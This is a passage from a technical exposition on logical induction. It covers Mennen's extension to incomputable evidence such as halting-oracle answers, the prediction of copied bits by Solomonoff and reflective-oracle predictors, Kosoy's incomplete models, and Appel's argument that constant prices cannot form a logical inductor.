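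| Property | What it needs | Status when D is incomputable |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence, coherence, non-dogmatism | One or two sentences and some constants in the trader's program | Unchanged |
| Provability induction | A dated record instead of a program for D | Holds, and also covers patterns in the sensor's bits |
| Calibration | A dated record and prices computable from it | Should hold |
| Unbiasedness with prompt feedback | Results that traders can read before the next bet | Proved for one bit a day |
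| Learning the frequency of a fair coin | Independent tosses | Forecasts approach 50 cents with probability 1 |
| Domination of the universal semimeasure | Bits that D never reveals | False for the sensor's bits, where a comparison with efficient forecasters replaces it |
| Conditioning on new axioms | A positive limiting price for all the axioms together | Should hold for one axiom; the proof fails for coin tosses, which should go through D |
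| Introspection | A language that can describe the record | Basic form holds with that addition |
| Self-trust | The same addition, and a proof that covers unseen bits | Sketch only |

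## What this implies for idealized reasoners

In Mennen's extension, the deductive process D can output evidence that no program could generate, such as the results of coin tosses. Each trader is still a polynomial-time program, and the market is still a program that computes prices from the evidence so far.

The forum post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* sketches a proof that if polynomial-time traders can't exploit a market, neither can exponential-time traders that trade only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. The nth of these is day 2^(2^n). By then, a polynomial-time trader has enough steps to imitate an exponential-time trader placing its nth order.

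However, a computable market cannot resist every computable trader. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces the reason to Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. The argument uses a sequence like the one described earlier, produced by a program that runs the market and always outputs the bit with the lower price. A trader with enough time to compute that sequence in advance could bet on every bit at even odds or better. To resist all such traders, a market would need incomputable prices.

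A logical inductor's limiting prices are incomputable even when D contains only theorems of Peano arithmetic. Provable sentences have a limiting price of $1 and refutable ones $0. A program that computed these prices to within 10 cents would therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and by a standard theorem of logic, no program can do this.

### Learning from a halting oracle

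A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether each computer program eventually stops. Suppose the deductive process D reveals the oracle's answer for program n on day n, while continuing to list theorems of arithmetic. The 2016 definition excludes this D because no program can produce all the answers, but Mennen's definition allows it.

The reasoner can learn things from the oracle that it can't learn from proofs. For example, one program searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If there isn't one, the program runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. A reasoner who learns only from Peano arithmetic's theorems never becomes certain, since non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of "this program never halts" below $1. With the oracle, D eventually reveals the sentence and its price rises to $1. As with any sensor,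 the price of the latest revealed answer also approaches $1.

The reasoner still can't foresee all the answers. Suppose that from some day on, the market always priced the correct answer above the wrong one before D revealed it. We could then write a program that contains the answers up to that day and runs the market from there, adding the higher-priced answer to the record each day. This program would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So on infinitely many days, the market must fail to price the correct answer above the wrong one.

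The market can learn patterns among the oracle's answers. If an efficient program lists other programs that provably run forever, then by provability induction the market comes to assign high probability to "never halts" for the listed programs, without first receiving the oracle's answers about them.

### A rule that covers half the bits

Suppose a sensor's odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and each even-numbered bit copies the one before, as in 00 11 11 00 11. The odd bits could come from a coin, or from someone trying to make the market's predictions wrong. The market isn't given the rule.

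On each even day n, a history-reading trader can find bit n−1 in D_{n−1} and buy the sentence that gives bit n the same value. It can use the earlier formula for buying yesterday's bit. It does nothing on odd days. Bit n appears in D before the trader's next bet, so the trader has only one open bet at a time and never risks more than a dollar.

Every bet wins, and every full share gains at least 10 cents, so the price of the copied value approaches $1 by the same argument as for yesterday's bit, whatever the odd bits are.

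The trader doesn't have to model the odd bits, because it can choose not to trade on odd days. This example is harder for Solomonoff induction, the best-known idealized method of prediction, because it is Bayesian and each of its hypotheses has to give a probability to every bit.

### Solomonoff's predictor on the same bits

Solomonoff induction uses the universal semimeasure, M. M(x) is the probability that a universal computer running a program of random bits produces output beginning with the string x, so hypotheses with short programs get more weight. After seeing x, the usual version predicts a 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x). If the bits come from a computable probability distribution, these predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This guarantee doesn't cover copied bits when no computable distribution generates the odd-numbered bits they copy.

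Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, constructed a copied-bit sequence on which the predicted probability of the correct even bit does not converge to 1. Their construction exploits programs that print x and then nothing else. Because of these programs, M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x), and the difference is in effect the probability that the sequence ends at x.

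To make this difference large, Lattimore and colleagues fix a number n and build a string one bit at a time. Whenever M gives one of the two next bits a value above 1/2^n, they add the other bit. Each step discards at least 1/2^n of M's total, so the process must stop. It ends at a string z for which M(z0) + M(z1) is at most 2/2^n. But M(z) is much larger, at least some constant divided by n², because a short program can follow this recipe once it has n. So for large n, nearly all the programs that produce z, by weight, print nothing after it. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings for larger and larger n, then double every bit.

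On this sequence, the probability M gives the correct bit still stays above some positive constant, and the wrong bit's probability tends to zero. The remaining probability goes to the possibility that the sequence ends. Dividing by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x) removes that possibility. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized predictions do converge to 1, for the copying rule and for any other computable rule that correctly predicts infinitely many of the bits.

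The rule must be able to decline to predict. To predict the halting oracle's answers, for example, one could run program n and predict "halts" if it stops. This method is never wrong, but if the program runs forever, so does the method, and it never declines. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules of this kind.

Their proof relies on another group's unpublished result and gives no rate of convergence. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives one using a different proof. If the rule has a program of k bits, the normalized predictor's squared errors on the bits the rule determines add up to at most a constant times k⁴ × 4^k. The sum of the unsquared errors can exceed any fixed limit as the sequence gets longer.

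### An explicit bound, at the price of an oracle

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves a much smaller bound for a more powerful predictor. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "is this program more than 50% likely to output 1?", where the program may use random bits and consult the same oracle. A program could try to make the oracle's answer wrong by asking about itself and then outputting the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no at random. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 50%, and the definition accepts either answer at that threshold.

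Kusum's predictor, ξ, combines all the hypotheses that programs with this oracle can express. It gives a weight of at least 1/2^K to a hypothesis whose shortest description is K bits long. Unlike a mixture of all computable predictors, which is not computable, ξ is one of its own hypotheses. Other hypotheses can therefore use its forecasts.

One such hypothesis is that each even bit copies the one before, and that ξ's forecasts are right for the odd bits. It agrees with ξ on every odd bit, so the odd bits can't count against it, however strange they are. On even bits it gives the true value a probability of 1, while ξ gives it some probability p_n. Because the hypothesis has a fixed weight in the mixture, the product of all these p_n can never fall below 1/2^(K+C). Here K is the length of a program for the copying rule, and C is a constant that depends on neither the rule nor the bits. Taking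 logarithms,

the sum of −ln p_n over the even bits is at most (K + C) ln 2.

For example, if K + C is 100 bits, the limit is 69.3. Each even bit with p_n below 0.9 uses more than 0.105 of that 69.3, so there can be at most 657 such bits.

Kusum's main theorem also covers rules that only restrict the probability of the next bit to a range, such as "at least 70% after two 1s in a row". Under any distribution that obeys the rule, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than ε is at most (K + C) ln 2 / (2ε²). If K + C is 100 bits and ε is 0.1, this bound is about 3,466. For copied bits, the theorem gives a weaker bound than the direct calculation.

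Logical induction has no comparable guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues say that its properties hold only in the limit or "asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds)". They also prove that a market still meets the logical induction criterion after any change to its prices on finitely many days, so the criterion cannot set a deadline for learning anything.

A particular algorithm can do better than the criterion requires. For the modified algorithm, the earlier bound on mispriced sensor bits also applies to the copying trader, since that trader always risks less than its smallest budget of $1. If the trader is kth on the algorithm's list, the copied value can cost less than 90 cents on at most 30 × 2^k even days after the trader joins. But k grows exponentially with the length of the trader's program, so the bound is doubly exponential in that length, whereas Kusum's bound is proportional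 to the length of the rule's program.

Some of this gap comes from the weights in the 2016 construction, which shrink faster than they need to. If we replaced the factor of 1/2^k for the kth trader with 1/(k(k+1)), the pool's losses would still be at most $2. For the 20th trader, the bound would fall from about 31 million days to 12,600.

No program can run Kusum's predictor, because it needs the oracle. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can keep revising its guess at each answer until the guess settles, but nobody can tell when it has settled. The modified algorithm is also impractical, but it needs only the record of past bits.

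### Kosoy's incomplete models

Mennen compares the proposal with a construction by Kosoy in section 3 of *Forecasting using incomplete models*, in the May 2017 version that was online when Mennen wrote. Besides the omission of computability and theorems, Mennen lists a third difference, which is that Kosoy works in a continuous setting. In this setting, an observation can be a real number, such as a temperature, and each forecast is a probability distribution over the whole infinite future.

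Kosoy also uses copied bits as an example. An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions that includes every mixture of its members, such as the set of all distributions in which the copying rule holds. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability 1 to every model on the list that contains the true distribution. This holds even if whoever chooses the arbitrary bits sees the forecasts first.

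The proof gives each model a gambler that bets only when its expected profit is positive under every distribution in the model, and the copying trader bets in the same way. If the forecasts kept straying from a true model, its gambler's winnings would grow without limit, which the forecaster's prices prevent. Kosoy's theorem covers a wider range of observations than Kusum's, but it gives no rate of convergence.

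### A reasoner who starts with the final prices

A logical inductor's prices converge to coherent limits, but a perfect reasoner that quoted those limiting prices from the first day would not be a logical inductor.

The simplest case is a series of coin tosses. The limiting price of each toss is $1 for the outcome that occurs and $0 for the other. Suppose a market quotes these prices from the start, so it prices every toss correctly in advance. On day n, a trader can buy n shares of the losing outcome of toss n at $0. D_{n−1} does not contain the result, so in some plausible world the shares are worth n dollars. Although the shares always turn out to be worthless, the trader exploits the market by the definition, because its net worth across plausible worlds is never negative and has no upper bound.

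*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* (Alex Appel, 2018) gives a more general argument, which applies to any prices that never change, as long as D leaves enough sentences unsettled. The argument uses an infinite sequence of undetermined bits. For each m, there are 2^m sentences that each specify a different possibility for the first m bits, and exactly one of them is true. Unless the prices of these sentences allow a riskless profit, they add up to one dollar, so at least one sentence costs no more than 1/2^m dollars.

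Appel's trader goes through all such sentences in order. Each day it sells what it holds and buys a dollar's worth of the next sentence. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and can never lose more than $1. When it reaches a sentence about ten bits that costs 1/1,024 of a dollar, it holds 1,024 shares, which would be worth $1,024 if the sentence were true. Longer strings give larger gains without limit, so the trader exploits the market. A real logical inductor's prices change, so this trader might not get its dollar back.

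Appel concluded that the criterion seems too strong and suggested two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. One is to ignore gains that occur only in a set of worlds with zero probability. The other is to require that the trader's net worth tend to infinity in some world, because in Appel's example it only spikes occasionally and then returns to −$1.

A comment under the post sketches an argument that constant prices fail the second test too. A trader looks for sentences φ₁, φ₂, … such that "φ₁ and … and φ_n" costs at most 1/2^n dollars, and spends that amount on it. If it picks a sentence that leaves the price too high, it can sell its shares at the price it paid and try another. It spends at most a dollar in total, and if all the sentences are true, it ends up with an unlimited number of winning shares.

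Abram Demski, a researcher who has worked on logical induction, discussed the result on LessWrong in 2021 and called it "puzzling but far from damning". Demski said that constant prices can meet a weaker criterion, and described from memory a theorem from unpublished work done mostly by Sam Eisenstat. Under this theorem, if a rule for turning the record so far into prices meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process, it also meets the original one. Demski warned that the theorem might need further technical assumptions.

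On this view, the criterion matters mainly for rules that must work whatever D reveals, such as Mennen's modified algorithm. A reasoner who quotes the limiting prices from day 1 does not follow such a rule, because the limiting price of toss 1,000 depends on how the coin will land. Those prices can work only for a D whose results someone already knows, which Demski describes as replacing induction with "simple foreknowledge". If the theorem is right, the weaker criterion would admit no new general-purpose rules. Demski later told another reader that the work had not been written up.
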